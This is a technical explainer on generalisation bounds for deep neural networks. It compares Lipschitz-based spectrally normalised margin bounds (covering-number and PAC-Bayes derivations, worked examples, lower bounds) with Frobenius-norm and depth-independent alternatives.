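# Generalisation bounds for deep networks without Lipschitz constants, compared with norm-based bounds

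## What a generalisation bound promises, and how Lipschitz constants enter it

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. The best-known bounds for deep neural networks contain the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the output can change per unit change in the input. For networks of ordinary size, these bounds are far too large to guarantee anything. Many alternatives avoid the Lipschitz constant wholly or partly. They differ in what they assume, how large the bounds are and which network the guarantee covers.

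### Training error, test error and the gap

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, consists of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Suppose a classifier learns from n of them. Its training error is the share of those n examples it gets wrong. Its test error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, which researchers estimate on photographs kept out of training. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, so a network with a training error of 0% and a test error of 14% has a gap of 14 percentage points.

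Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, spell out the assumption behind these definitions: all examples, old and new, are independent draws from one unknown distribution. A guarantee of this kind therefore does not cover a network that learned from daylight photographs and then has to work at night. Within the assumption, a bound usually has this form:

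With probability at least 1 − δ, test error ≤ training error + complexity term.

The probability is over the random draw of the training set, so with δ = 0.01 the inequality fails for at most one training set in a hundred. The complexity term depends on n, on δ and on some property of the network, its function class or its training. Many such theorems hold for every function in a class at once, which is called uniform convergence, so they apply to whichever function in the class the training algorithm returns.

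For a network with no training errors, a complexity term of 0.2 means that its error rate on new examples is at most 20%. A term of 1 or more means only that the error rate is at most 100%, so the bound is vacuous: it adds nothing to what was already known. If noise in the data makes even the best possible classifier err with probability q, then, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a network that fits its training set perfectly has a gap of at least q. No correct bound on the gap can therefore go below q, however large n becomes.

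A held-out test set estimates test error more directly than a generalisation bound does, and usually more precisely. A bound is appealing because it relates the gap between training and test error to a measurable property of the network or its training, and so might explain why the gap is small.

### Networks, margins and the ramp loss

A ReLU network with L layers multiplies its input by a weight matrix W_1, sets every negative entry of the result to zero, multiplies by W_2, and so on up to W_L, after which it leaves the values as they are. As a formula,

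f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} σ(… σ(W_1 x))), where σ(t) = max(t, 0).

Most networks also add a constant vector, the bias, at each layer. The last layer produces one number per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest number.

The margin of an example is the output for the correct class minus the largest output for any other class. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a large one means the outputs would have to change a lot to alter the prediction.

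Counting errors is awkward in a proof because the count jumps between 0 and 1 when the margin crosses zero. The ramp loss replaces the jump with a straight line that falls from 1 at a margin of zero to 0 at a margin of γ. The loss stays at 1 for negative margins and at 0 for margins above γ. It is never less than the error count, so an upper limit on the average ramp loss is also an upper limit on the error rate. Its slope is at most 1/γ in size, so a change in the margin changes the loss by at most that amount divided by γ.

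### How much can a class of functions fit?

Rademacher complexity measures how flexible a class of functions is. Each training example x_i is given a random sign ε_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average agreement between a function h and the signs is (1/n) Σ ε_i h(x_i), and the Rademacher complexity is the expected value, over the random signs, of the largest average agreement that any function in the class achieves. A class with a single function has complexity zero, because positive and negative signs are equally likely and its agreement with them averages out to zero.

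Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, start from a standard inequality that joins these pieces. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

test error ≤ average ramp loss on the training set + 2 × Rademacher complexity + 3√(ln(1/δ)/2n),

where the complexity is that of the ramp losses rather than of the raw outputs. With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.01 the last term is about 0.02, so nearly everything hangs on the middle one. Ramp losses lie between 0 and 1. If the class is so rich that its losses can match any pattern of signs, the Rademacher complexity is about 1/2, the middle term is about 1, and the bound is vacuous.

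Proofs often use covering numbers to show that the middle term is smaller. The covering number at accuracy ε is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within ε of one of them. An infinite class then behaves like a finite list, up to an error of ε, and the Rademacher complexity of a finite list grows only with the square root of the logarithm of its length.

### The random-label experiment

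Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a network's architecture and training algorithm need not keep the class small. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and retrained the same networks with the same settings. An Inception network with 1.65 million weights, trained without weight decay or data augmentation, classified its training images perfectly with both the true and the random labels. Its accuracy on new images was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about chance level, after training on the random ones. On ImageNet, which is larger and has 1,000 categories, the network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million random labels.

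Any complexity term that depends only on the architecture, n and δ has the same value in both runs. A valid bound has to cover the random-label run, where the gap is about 90 points, so the term must be at least about 0.9. For the network trained on true labels, whose test error is about 14%, the same theorem then gives an upper limit of about 90% or more, which is no better than guessing. Bounds based on the VC dimension (the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way) fail for this reason, and so do bounds based on the Rademacher complexity of everything the architecture can express. Zhang and colleagues extended the objection to uniform stability, which limits how much a trained model can change when one training example is replaced, because it does not depend on the labels either.

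Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that ordinary training also produced the functions that fitted the random labels, so it is no answer either to say that training reaches only a small and simple part of what the architecture can express. The experiment leaves open a bound that depends on the particular weights that training found, because those weights can differ between the two runs. Margin bounds are of this sort, and Sterkenburg and colleagues relay the statistician Mikhail Belkin's remark that the experiment does not yet exclude them.

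### From weight norms to Lipschitz constants

A bound that depends on the weights has to summarise each weight matrix as a number, usually a norm. The table gives three common norms for the matrix diag(3, 1), which triples the first coordinate of a vector and leaves the second unchanged, and for the identity matrix of a layer 1,000 neurons wide, which changes nothing.

| Norm | Definition | diag(3, 1) | Identity, width 1,000 |
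|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | Largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector | 3 | 1 |
| Frobenius | Square root of the sum of the squared entries | √10 ≈ 3.16 | √1,000 ≈ 31.6 |
| (2,1) | Sum of the lengths of the columns | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1,000 |

The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, which is never larger than the (2,1) norm. The choice of norm hardly matters for a small matrix, but for a wide layer it can change the value by a factor as large as the width.

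The product of the layers' spectral norms, which bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, enters the generalisation bound through covering numbers. To cover a class of networks, Bartlett and colleagues make a finite list of matrices for each layer and replace every weight matrix with a nearby entry from its list. Replacing W_1 shifts the output of the first layer a little. The ReLU cannot enlarge the shift, but the second layer can stretch it by up to the spectral norm of W_2, the third layer by up to the spectral norm of W_3, and so on to the output. A larger product of these norms therefore requires finer lists to keep the final error below ε, which increases the covering number. The ramp loss then divides the output error by the margin γ, so the complexity term contains the product of the spectral norms divided by γ.

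That product is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, but researchers use "Lipschitz constant" for two different quantities, and a bound can contain either.

### The input Lipschitz constant

The input Lipschitz constant of a network f is the most its output can change per unit change in the input. It equals the largest spectral norm, over all inputs x, of the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to x. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network.

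Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly remains NP-hard even for very restricted networks. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) studies networks that only add up their hidden units, f(x) = Σ ReLU(a_r · x). The Lipschitz constant of such a network is the length of the longest vector obtainable by adding up some subset of the vectors a_r, and 100 hidden units give about 10^30 subsets. Approximating the constant is also NP-hard for networks of three or more layers, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025).

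In practice people therefore compute the product of the spectral norms, which takes little computation and is never smaller than the true constant, but can be much larger. Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks on two-dimensional inputs, where a grid search comes close to the true value. With four layers, the product was 33 and the grid-search estimate was 6.6. With ten, they were 19,248 and 17.1. The product would be exact only if the direction each layer stretches most were mapped onto the direction the next layer stretches most, which seldom happens in a trained network.

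*Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the tent-shaped function 1/2 − σ(x − 1/2) − σ(1/2 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1. The function rises with slope 1 and falls with slope −1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two weight matrices each have spectral norm √2, so the product of their norms is 2. Composing m copies of the function gives the same function, so the Lipschitz constant is still 1, but the product of the norms is 2^m, which exceeds a million at m = 20.

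It is less clear whether the true Lipschitz constant of a deep network also grows with depth. For wide networks with random weights, *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper bound that grows exponentially with depth and a lower bound that does not grow with depth.

On large networks, the product far exceeds the sensitivity observed in practice. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), Khromov and Singh compared it with the greatest sensitivity they could find at actual images for ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) reports results for a transformer language model with 145 million weights, trained with caps on those weights. With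 a tight cap, the guaranteed constant was 10, but accuracy fell to 21.2%, against 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. A cap loose enough to match the baseline's accuracy raised the guaranteed constant to 10^264.

The self-attention layers in standard transformers multiply functions of the input by one another, so their sensitivity increases without limit as the input grows. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that these layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. They have one only when the inputs are restricted to a bounded region.

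### The weight Lipschitz constant

The weight Lipschitz constant is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the weights, over all allowed weights. It appears in bounds that treat training as a path through weight space and depend on how much of that space the path occupies. These bounds count nearby weights as nearly the same classifier, which requires that a small change in the weights produce only a small change in the loss.

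This constant need not be finite. Consider a network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = w_2 σ(w_1 x). When the neuron is active, a unit change in w_1 changes the output by w_2 x, which is unbounded if w_2 is. Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023) make the same objection to earlier bounds of this family in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, and add that limiting the weights helps little, since the constant is then typically exponential in depth. *Lipschitz widths* (2021) shows that when every weight is between −1 and 1, the map from weights to network function has a Lipschitz constant of order nW^n, where n is depth here and W is width. For ten layers of 100 neurons, nW^n is 10^21.

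### Degrees of avoidance

Some bounds still use the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input, but replace the product of spectral norms with a smaller upper limit on that constant. Shi and colleagues use the fact that the two hidden neurons in their tent function are never active together to recover the exact constant of 1, however often the function is repeated. The gains on trained networks are more modest. An improved method from Scaman and Virmaux lowered the estimate for their ten-layer network from 19,248 to 2,463, which is still 144 times the value found by grid search.

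Other bounds measure sensitivity only at the training examples. The difference of 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50 shows how much tighter this could make a bound. But the largest sensitivity found at a sample of points is only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, so it cannot be used in a theorem that requires an upper limit. A bound of this type needs its own proof, including an argument that low sensitivity at the training examples carries over to new ones.

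A bound can also avoid both constants. Dupuis and colleagues measure the distance between two settings of the weights by the average difference in their losses on the training examples, rather than by the distance between the weights themselves, so they need no Lipschitz constant to relate weights to losses. In exchange, their theorem has a more complicated term for the statistical dependence between the training data and the weights than earlier bounds had. Those earlier bounds had no input constant but did contain the weight constant, so a bound called "Lipschitz-free" is worth checking for both.

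### Four questions for any bound

Avoiding a Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a bound useful. Someone with a trained network in hand needs answers to four questions.

1. What number does it give? Many theorems hide constants and logarithms behind the notation O(·) and describe only how the bound scales. A bound that yields a figure can still be vacuous at the n available.
2. What does it assume? Nearly all need independent examples from one distribution. Some also need a bounded loss, limits on the weights, a particular training algorithm, or a quantity that nobody can compute from the training data.
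3. Does it hold for the network as trained? Several of the smallest published figures apply to a compressed copy of the network, or to the average over random perturbations of its weights, and the original network may behave differently.
4. Does it move with the real gap? The random-label experiment supplies a minimal test, since a bound should be much larger for the network trained on random labels. Passing it is compatible with being vacuous in both cases, and a bound can give a reasonable figure for one network while ranking a set of networks in the wrong order.

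## Computing the Lipschitz-based bound for a trained network

The best-known Lipschitz-based bound is the spectrally normalised margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues. Computing it requires the trained weights, the training inputs and the margins of the training examples. The bound applies to the unmodified trained network.

### The bound and its ingredients

For each layer i, let s_i be the spectral norm of the weight matrix W_i, and let M_i be a reference matrix of the same shape, which the user must choose before seeing the data. Each row of W_i holds the incoming weights of one neuron. Let b_i be the sum of the lengths of the rows of W_i − M_i, which is the (2,1) norm of the transposed difference. The spectral complexity of the network is

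R = (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_L) × (Σ_i (b_i / s_i)^(2/3))^(3/2).

The first bracket is the product of the spectral norms. The second is a correction factor, which grows with the distance between the weights and the reference matrices. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + Õ( ‖X‖ R ln(h) / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ).

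Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all n training inputs, h is the largest width in the network, including the input dimension, and Õ omits constants and further logarithms. If every input has length 1, then ‖X‖ = √n and the main term is R/(γ√n), up to logarithms.

The theorem assumes independent examples and activation functions that map zero to zero, but nothing about the training algorithm. R would also include the Lipschitz constants of any activations that can stretch distances, but the constant is 1 for ReLU and for max-pooling over non-overlapping windows.

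b_i depends on the size of the weights if M_i is zero, and on how far training moved them if M_i is the initial weights. For residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest setting M_i to the identity matrix.

The user can choose the margin γ after training because the theorem holds for all margins at once. A larger γ shrinks the complexity term but leaves more training examples short of the margin.

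### Where the product comes from

Bartlett and colleagues begin their proof with the finite list of matrices for a single layer. Let X_{i−1} be the matrix of the previous layer's outputs on all the training examples. For every allowed W_i, the list must contain a matrix that gives the same result as W_i when applied to X_{i−1}, up to an error of ε_i.

A result called Maurey's sparsification lemma supplies the list. It treats W_i − M_i as a weighted average of simple matrices that each have one non-zero entry. Draw k of these matrices at random, with probabilities equal to their weights in the average, and take the mean of the draws. The expected squared error is at most b_i²‖X_{i−1}‖²/k, so at least one set of draws does that well, and k = b_i²‖X_{i−1}‖²/ε_i² draws are enough. There are at most 2h² simple matrices to draw from and so at most (2h²)^k possible means. The logarithm of the length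 of the list is therefore at most

(b_i² ‖X_{i−1}‖² / ε_i²) × ln(2h²).

The second step follows the errors through the later layers. By the time it reaches the output, the error from layer i may have grown to ε_i × s_{i+1} × … × s_L. Suppose layer i may contribute a share α_i of a total output error ε. Its list must then have accuracy

ε_i = α_i ε / (s_{i+1} × … × s_L).

The earlier layers may also have enlarged the input to layer i, so ‖X_{i−1}‖ can be as large as ‖X‖ × s_1 × … × s_{i−1}. Putting both facts into the formula for the list, and leaving out the factor ln(2h²), gives

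b_i² ‖X‖² (s_1 … s_{i−1})² (s_{i+1} … s_L)² / (α_i² ε²) = (‖X‖²/ε²) × (s_1 … s_L)² × (b_i / (α_i s_i))².

The full product appears in this line. The norms of the earlier layers limit how much the signal can grow before it reaches layer i, and the norms of the later layers limit how much an error can grow afterwards.

The logarithms for the layers add up, and their sum is smallest when the shares α_i are proportional to (b_i/s_i)^(2/3). This minimum is ‖X‖²R²/ε², again omitting the factor ln(2h²).

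The third step turns this covering number into a bound. A change in the output can change the margin by at most twice as much, and the ramp loss divides the change by γ. The logarithm of the covering number of the losses is therefore C²/ε², with C = 2‖X‖R√(ln(2h²))/γ. Dudley's entropy integral, which combines covering numbers at successively finer accuracies, bounds the Rademacher complexity by about 18 C ln(n)/n. The complexity term is twice this quantity.

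So far the limits on the norms are fixed in advance. To cover whatever norms training produces, Bartlett and colleagues apply the argument to a grid of possible values and divide δ among them. This loosens the bound by a constant factor and some logarithms.

### The PAC-Bayes derivation

In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) reach a similar bound without covering numbers. They add random noise to the weights and ask how much it takes to change the network's predictions.

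A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of randomly drawn weights. The limit depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of those weights lies from a "prior" distribution chosen before seeing the data. Neyshabur and colleagues use the margin to carry the guarantee over to the network without noise. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every output by less than γ/4 on every possible input. Margins then change by less than γ/2, so an example that the original network gets wrong has a margin below γ/2 after the noise. A training example with a margin above γ also stays above γ/2. It follows that

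test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + 4√((KL + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1)).

The proof then has to find out how much noise meets this condition. Let U_i be the noise added to W_i, with a spectral norm of at most s_i/L, and let B be the greatest length of an input. The change in the output is at most

e × B × (s_1 × … × s_L) × Σ_i ‖U_i‖/s_i,

where e ≈ 2.718 and ‖U_i‖ is the spectral norm of the noise. The product enters the proof here, for the same reason as before: each later layer may stretch the disturbance.

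Because of the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, Neyshabur and colleagues can give every layer the same spectral norm β without changing the function. They draw the noise for each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With probability at least 1/2, the spectral norm of the noise is then at most σ√(2h ln(4Lh)) in every layer. Apart from a small adjustment, the largest σ that the proof allows is

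σ = γ / (42 L B β^(L−1) √(h ln(4Lh))).

For a network with five layers of width 1,000, spectral norms of 3, inputs of length 1 and γ = 10, the formula gives a σ of about 0.000006. If the weights were independent normal draws with the same spectral norms, a typical weight would be about 0.05, roughly 8,000 times larger. The noise has to be this small because the proof bounds its worst-case effect on the margin.

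The prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with the same σ, so the KL divergence is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². A small σ therefore makes the bound large. Since the prior may not depend on the trained weights, the proof again uses a grid, this time of values for β. Up to constants and logarithms, the complexity term is

(B / (γ√n)) × (s_1 × … × s_L) × L√h × (Σ_i ‖W_i‖_F² / s_i²)^(1/2),

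where ‖W_i‖_F is the Frobenius norm.

The two bounds contain the same product but differ in the correction factor. The PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues replaces the (2,1) norm in the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues with the Frobenius norm, multiplied by the depth and the square root of the width h. The original version of the paper by Bartlett and colleagues used the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, so each bound was smaller in some cases. The (2,1) norm in the revised version is at most √h times the Frobenius norm, so the covering bound is now never larger, up to constants and logarithms. The bounds agree when all neurons in a layer have incoming weights of the same length and the layers are alike. If one neuron has all the nonzero incoming weights in its layer, the PAC-Bayes correction is √h times larger, or about 32 times at width 1,000.

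### A worked example

The example network has inputs of length 1, n = 50,000 training examples and a margin of γ = 10. Every layer has a spectral norm of 3 and a (2,1) norm 30 times as large, so b_i/s_i = 30 and the correction factor is 30 × L^(3/2). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | Product ÷ (γ√n) | Correction factor | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
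| 5 | 243 | 0.11 | 335 | 36 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 26 | 949 | 25,000 |

With five layers, the product alone gives 0.11, which looks reasonable, but the correction factor makes the bound vacuous. With ten layers, the product alone makes it vacuous. Constants and logarithms make the bound much larger still. The version with explicit constants in Bartlett and colleagues' appendix gives about 560,000 for the five-layer network at width 1,000.

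A ratio of 30 is a generous assumption for wide layers. If the reference matrix is zero and every neuron's incoming weight vector has the same length, the ratio is at least √h, which is about 32 at width 1,000. For independent normal weights, it is about h/2, or 500 at the same width. The ratio can be smaller if the reference matrix is the initialisation and training moves the weights only a little.

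Capping the spectral norms during training also limits the margins, which reduces the benefit. If the product of the norms is P and the inputs have length 1, no output vector is longer than P and no margin exceeds √2 × P. For any γ above that limit, every training example falls short of the margin and the first term of the bound is 100%. A useful bound therefore requires P/γ to be at least 0.71. Even at that value, the complexity term for five layers is 0.71 × 335/√50,000, or about 1.06, before any constants. By this calculation, a small Lipschitz constant is not enough to make the bound useful, although one is attainable on simple tasks. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* reports a transformer with a constant below 2 that reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text.

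Neyshabur and colleagues make a related comparison with the VC dimension, which is roughly L²h² for such networks. Even when the product divided by the margin is about 1, their bound improves on the VC bound only if the Frobenius norm of a layer is well below √(h/L) times its spectral norm. Random matrices do not meet this condition, so the weights need some structure, such as low rank or many similar neurons.

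### Obtaining the spectral norms

For a fully connected layer, power iteration estimates the spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the weight matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. The estimates approach the norm from below, but the bound is guaranteed only if the value used is at least as large as the norm.

Gram iteration, the method of *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023), approaches the spectral norm from above. Each round replaces the matrix with the product of its transpose and itself. After t rounds, the estimate is the 2^t-th root of the Frobenius norm of the current matrix. For diag(3, 1), whose spectral norm is 3, the Frobenius norm is 3.162. One round lowers the estimate to 3.009, and a second lowers it to 3.00006.

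A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so its full matrix is very large and repeats each weight many times. If the filter wraps around the edges of the image, the matrix splits into many small blocks, and Gram iteration can treat each block separately. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) proves an upper bound on the matrix's spectral norm that depends only on the filter weights, so the amount of computation does not increase with the resolution of the image.

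### Margins on true and random labels

Although the bound is vacuous, the quantities in it may still distinguish networks that generalise from those that do not. Bartlett and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an early convolutional network for images, using plain stochastic gradient descent without weight decay, batch normalisation or other regularisation. They trained it with both true and random labels on datasets that included CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which many methods reach about 1% test error.

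On CIFAR-10, the product of the spectral norms was larger with random labels, as was the generalisation gap. But the product kept growing during training after the gap had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth.

The margins alone were no better as a guide, because their distributions over the training set looked similar for true and random labels. This is not surprising, since doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction. Bartlett and colleagues therefore divided each margin by R‖X‖/n, which sets the scale for margins in the bound. After this normalisation, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones.

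The normalised margins also mostly put the datasets in a sensible order:

- MNIST with true labels had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10.
- MNIST with random labels had smaller ones than CIFAR-10 with true labels, and slightly smaller ones than CIFAR-10 with random labels.
- CIFAR-100, which sorts the same kind of photographs into 100 classes, came out about level with CIFAR-10 with random labels.

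The last result fits the high test error on CIFAR-100, but it also shows how coarse the measure is, because CIFAR-100 has real patterns to learn, unlike random labels. During training, the distribution of normalised margins stabilised even though the weights kept growing. Weight decay hardly changed this distribution and did little to reduce test error.

These experiments compare only relative sizes, since Bartlett and colleagues rescaled the curves and left out the logarithms. They also used the sum of absolute weights from the first version of the theorem in the plots, but found that using the (2,1) norm instead made a negligible difference. The experiments cover only a handful of datasets and one architecture, so they cannot establish how well the bound tracks the gap across many networks.

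### What the lower bound rules out

A better proof might remove the product altogether. Bartlett and colleagues show that this is impossible for a proof that uses nothing but the spectral norms. Consider all ReLU networks with one output, hidden layers of at least two neurons and a product of spectral norms of at most r. Their theorem 3.4 gives a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of the outputs:

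Rademacher complexity ≥ c‖X‖r/n, for a fixed constant c > 0.

(The printed theorem omits the division by n, which the paper's own definition of Rademacher complexity requires.)

The proof builds linear functions a · x out of ReLU networks. The first layer computes a · x and −a · x, and the ReLU keeps whichever is positive. The middle layers pass the two values on unchanged, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first, which recovers a · x. The spectral norm is √2 times the length of a for the first layer, 1 for each middle layer, and √2 for the last. Networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most r therefore include every linear function with a weight vector of length up to r/2. The Rademacher complexity of these linear functions alone is proportional to r.

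Any upper bound on this complexity that uses only the product of the spectral norms must therefore grow at least as fast as the product. The lower bound does not include the correction factor, so it does not show that the factor is necessary. For the five-layer example, the lower bound divided by the margin is about 0.04, while the upper bound is 36 even without its constants.

Later lower bounds close part of this gap. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) proves a lower bound for networks with one hidden layer that exceeds the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about √h. The ReLU causes this extra factor, which does not arise in linear networks. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) finds the same √h factor for deeper networks when only the spectral norms are bounded, and extends the argument to a family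 of norms that includes the Frobenius norm. Bounding each matrix separately in one of these norms generally leaves a product of the norms in the bound, whichever of them is used.

According to Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, the lower bounds reflect the size of the outputs more than the complexity of the class. Multiplying all outputs by 1,000 multiplies their Rademacher complexity by 1,000 without changing the classifier's predictions. The lower bounds do not cover the ramp loss, which never exceeds 1 however large the outputs become. They also do not rule out bounds that use further information, such as how the layers fit together, how the network behaves on the training data or which solutions the training algorithm tends to find.

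### The product in recent bounds

Much of the recent work still uses operator norms, most commonly the spectral norm. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, describe the two bounds of 2017 as vacuous by large margins. Their bound raises the product of norms to a power that the user can tune for each layer after training. When the power is zero, the product appears only in logarithms, and the bound instead counts roughly width times rank for each layer. Nong and Ledent do the same for networks in which most weights are zero or nearly zero, and their bound counts the non-zero weights. Both papers can also replace the norms of the earlier layers with the measured size of the hidden outputs, but they keep the norms of the later layers. Nong and Ledent acknowledge that their bounds are still vacuous for large, deep networks.

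Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) refine the PAC-Bayes proof in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*. They argue that equal noise on every weight ignores the network's greater sensitivity in some directions, so they use less noise in those directions. When the sensitivity is confined to a few directions, the number of classes replaces the width in the correction factor, but the product of the spectral norms is unchanged.

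*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the hidden features directly instead of the product of the layers' spectral norms, which gives only an upper limit on the features' size. The resulting bound can be exponentially smaller than one based on spectral norms.

The product can also be small for specially built networks. Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, start from a bound containing the product of the operator norms, which they note "can generically be very large". They then construct weights that fit the training data perfectly and have an operator norm of 1 in every layer after the first, so the product does not grow with depth. The construction requires no more training examples than the input has dimensions, which for MNIST means at most 784 images. Because it sets the weights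 by formula, it does not show that gradient descent would produce a network with such a small product.

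## Replacing the spectral norm with other layer norms

The spectral bound multiplies the product of the layers' spectral norms by a correction factor that grows with depth and usually with width. Using the Frobenius norm instead removes most of the correction factor but makes the product larger. Other bounds depend on how far training moved the weights, or use structure in the weight matrices, such as shared filters, low rank or many zeros.

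### Peeling off one layer at a time

In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir bound the Rademacher complexity without covering numbers. They remove the layers from the expression one at a time, a technique called peeling.

The networks considered here have one output, and each weight matrix W_i has Frobenius norm at most m_i. The aim is to bound the expected value, over random signs ε_j, of the largest agreement (1/n) Σ_j ε_j f(x_j) that any such network f achieves. The basic argument has three steps.

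1. The last layer is a single row of weights, of length at most m_L, applied to the hidden outputs z_j. The agreement is largest when this row points along the vector (1/n) Σ_j ε_j z_j, and it then equals m_L times the length of that vector. The factor m_L replaces the matrix W_L.
2. The hidden outputs still contain a ReLU. A contraction inequality removes it at the cost of a factor of 2.
3. The same two steps remove each earlier layer, until only the inputs are left. If no input is longer than B, the expected length of (1/n) Σ_j ε_j x_j is at most B/√n, because the random signs largely cancel.

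The result is 2^L × (m_1 × … × m_L) × B/√n, the form of a 2015 bound by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro. The factor of 2 per layer is generally unavoidable in this argument, so Golowich and colleagues move it to a place where it does less damage. Let S be n times the Rademacher complexity. By Jensen's inequality, every λ > 0 satisfies

S ≤ (1/λ) ln E[exp(λ × largest value of Σ_j ε_j f(x_j))].

They now peel inside the exponential. Each layer doubles the expectation, while the norms collect in the exponent. With P = m_1 × … × m_L, this gives

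S ≤ (1/λ) ln(2^L × E[exp(λP‖Σ_j ε_j x_j‖)]) ≤ (L ln 2)/λ + PB√n + λP²B²n/2.

The logarithm has turned 2^L into L ln 2. Choosing λ to make the first and last terms equal, and dividing by n, gives

Rademacher complexity ≤ (1 + √(2L ln 2)) × P × B/√n.

For a network with L = 20 layers, the factor in front of the product of Frobenius norms falls from about a million to 6.3. The width does not appear in the bound, and a grid over possible norms extends the guarantee to whatever norms training produces. However, the bound still contains the full product, so it again includes a factor of 2^L if every layer has norm 2.

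In a second version of the theorem, the norm of each layer is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron. This version covers activations other than ReLU, and its bound grows with √(L + ln d), where d is the input dimension, but the bound also contains a product of these norms over the layers.

### The price of rank

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. Its rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and its spectral norm is the largest singular value. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so every nonzero singular value increases it.

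Ledent and colleagues give an example in which using Frobenius norms makes the bound much larger. Suppose every layer has r singular values equal to 1 and the rest are zero. The product of the spectral norms is 1, but each Frobenius norm is √r, so the square of their product is r^L. With inputs of length 1 and a margin of 1, and ignoring constants, the Frobenius bound falls below 1 only when the number of training examples, n, exceeds L × r^L. For r = 10 and L = 5, that is 500,000 examples, ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. For ten layers, it is 10^11. Including the theorem's constants and the factor of 2 from the basic Rademacher inequality raises the five-layer figure to about 5.3 million.

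### Removing the dependence on depth

The factor √L can also be avoided in some cases. A network with a single neuron in every layer computes little more than one ReLU unit does, however many layers it has, so a good bound for such networks should not depend on depth.

Golowich and colleagues extend this observation to networks whose layers have Frobenius norms that multiply to at most M and spectral norms that multiply to at least Γ. The ratio of a layer's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm is at least 1, and equals 1 only for a matrix of rank one. These ratios multiply to at most M/Γ across all layers, so at least one of the first r layers has a ratio of at most (M/Γ)^(1/r). If M/Γ = 100 and r = 50, this bound is about 1.10, so that layer is close to rank one.

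Replacing that layer with a rank-one matrix changes the output only slightly. The new network squeezes its input through a single number, and everything after that point is a function of one variable, whose complexity does not depend on how many layers compute it. After choosing the best r, the bound on the complexity of the losses is, up to constants and logarithms of n,

(BM/γ) × the smaller of √(ln(M/Γ)) / n^(1/4) and √(L/n).

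The depth-independent term shrinks much more slowly than the other term as n grows. With 50,000 examples and M/Γ = 100, it is smaller only for networks with more than about 1,000 layers. It is also independent of depth only if M/Γ stays bounded as layers are added. In the rank example, each layer multiplies M/Γ by √10, so ln(M/Γ) is proportional to L and the term depends on depth again.

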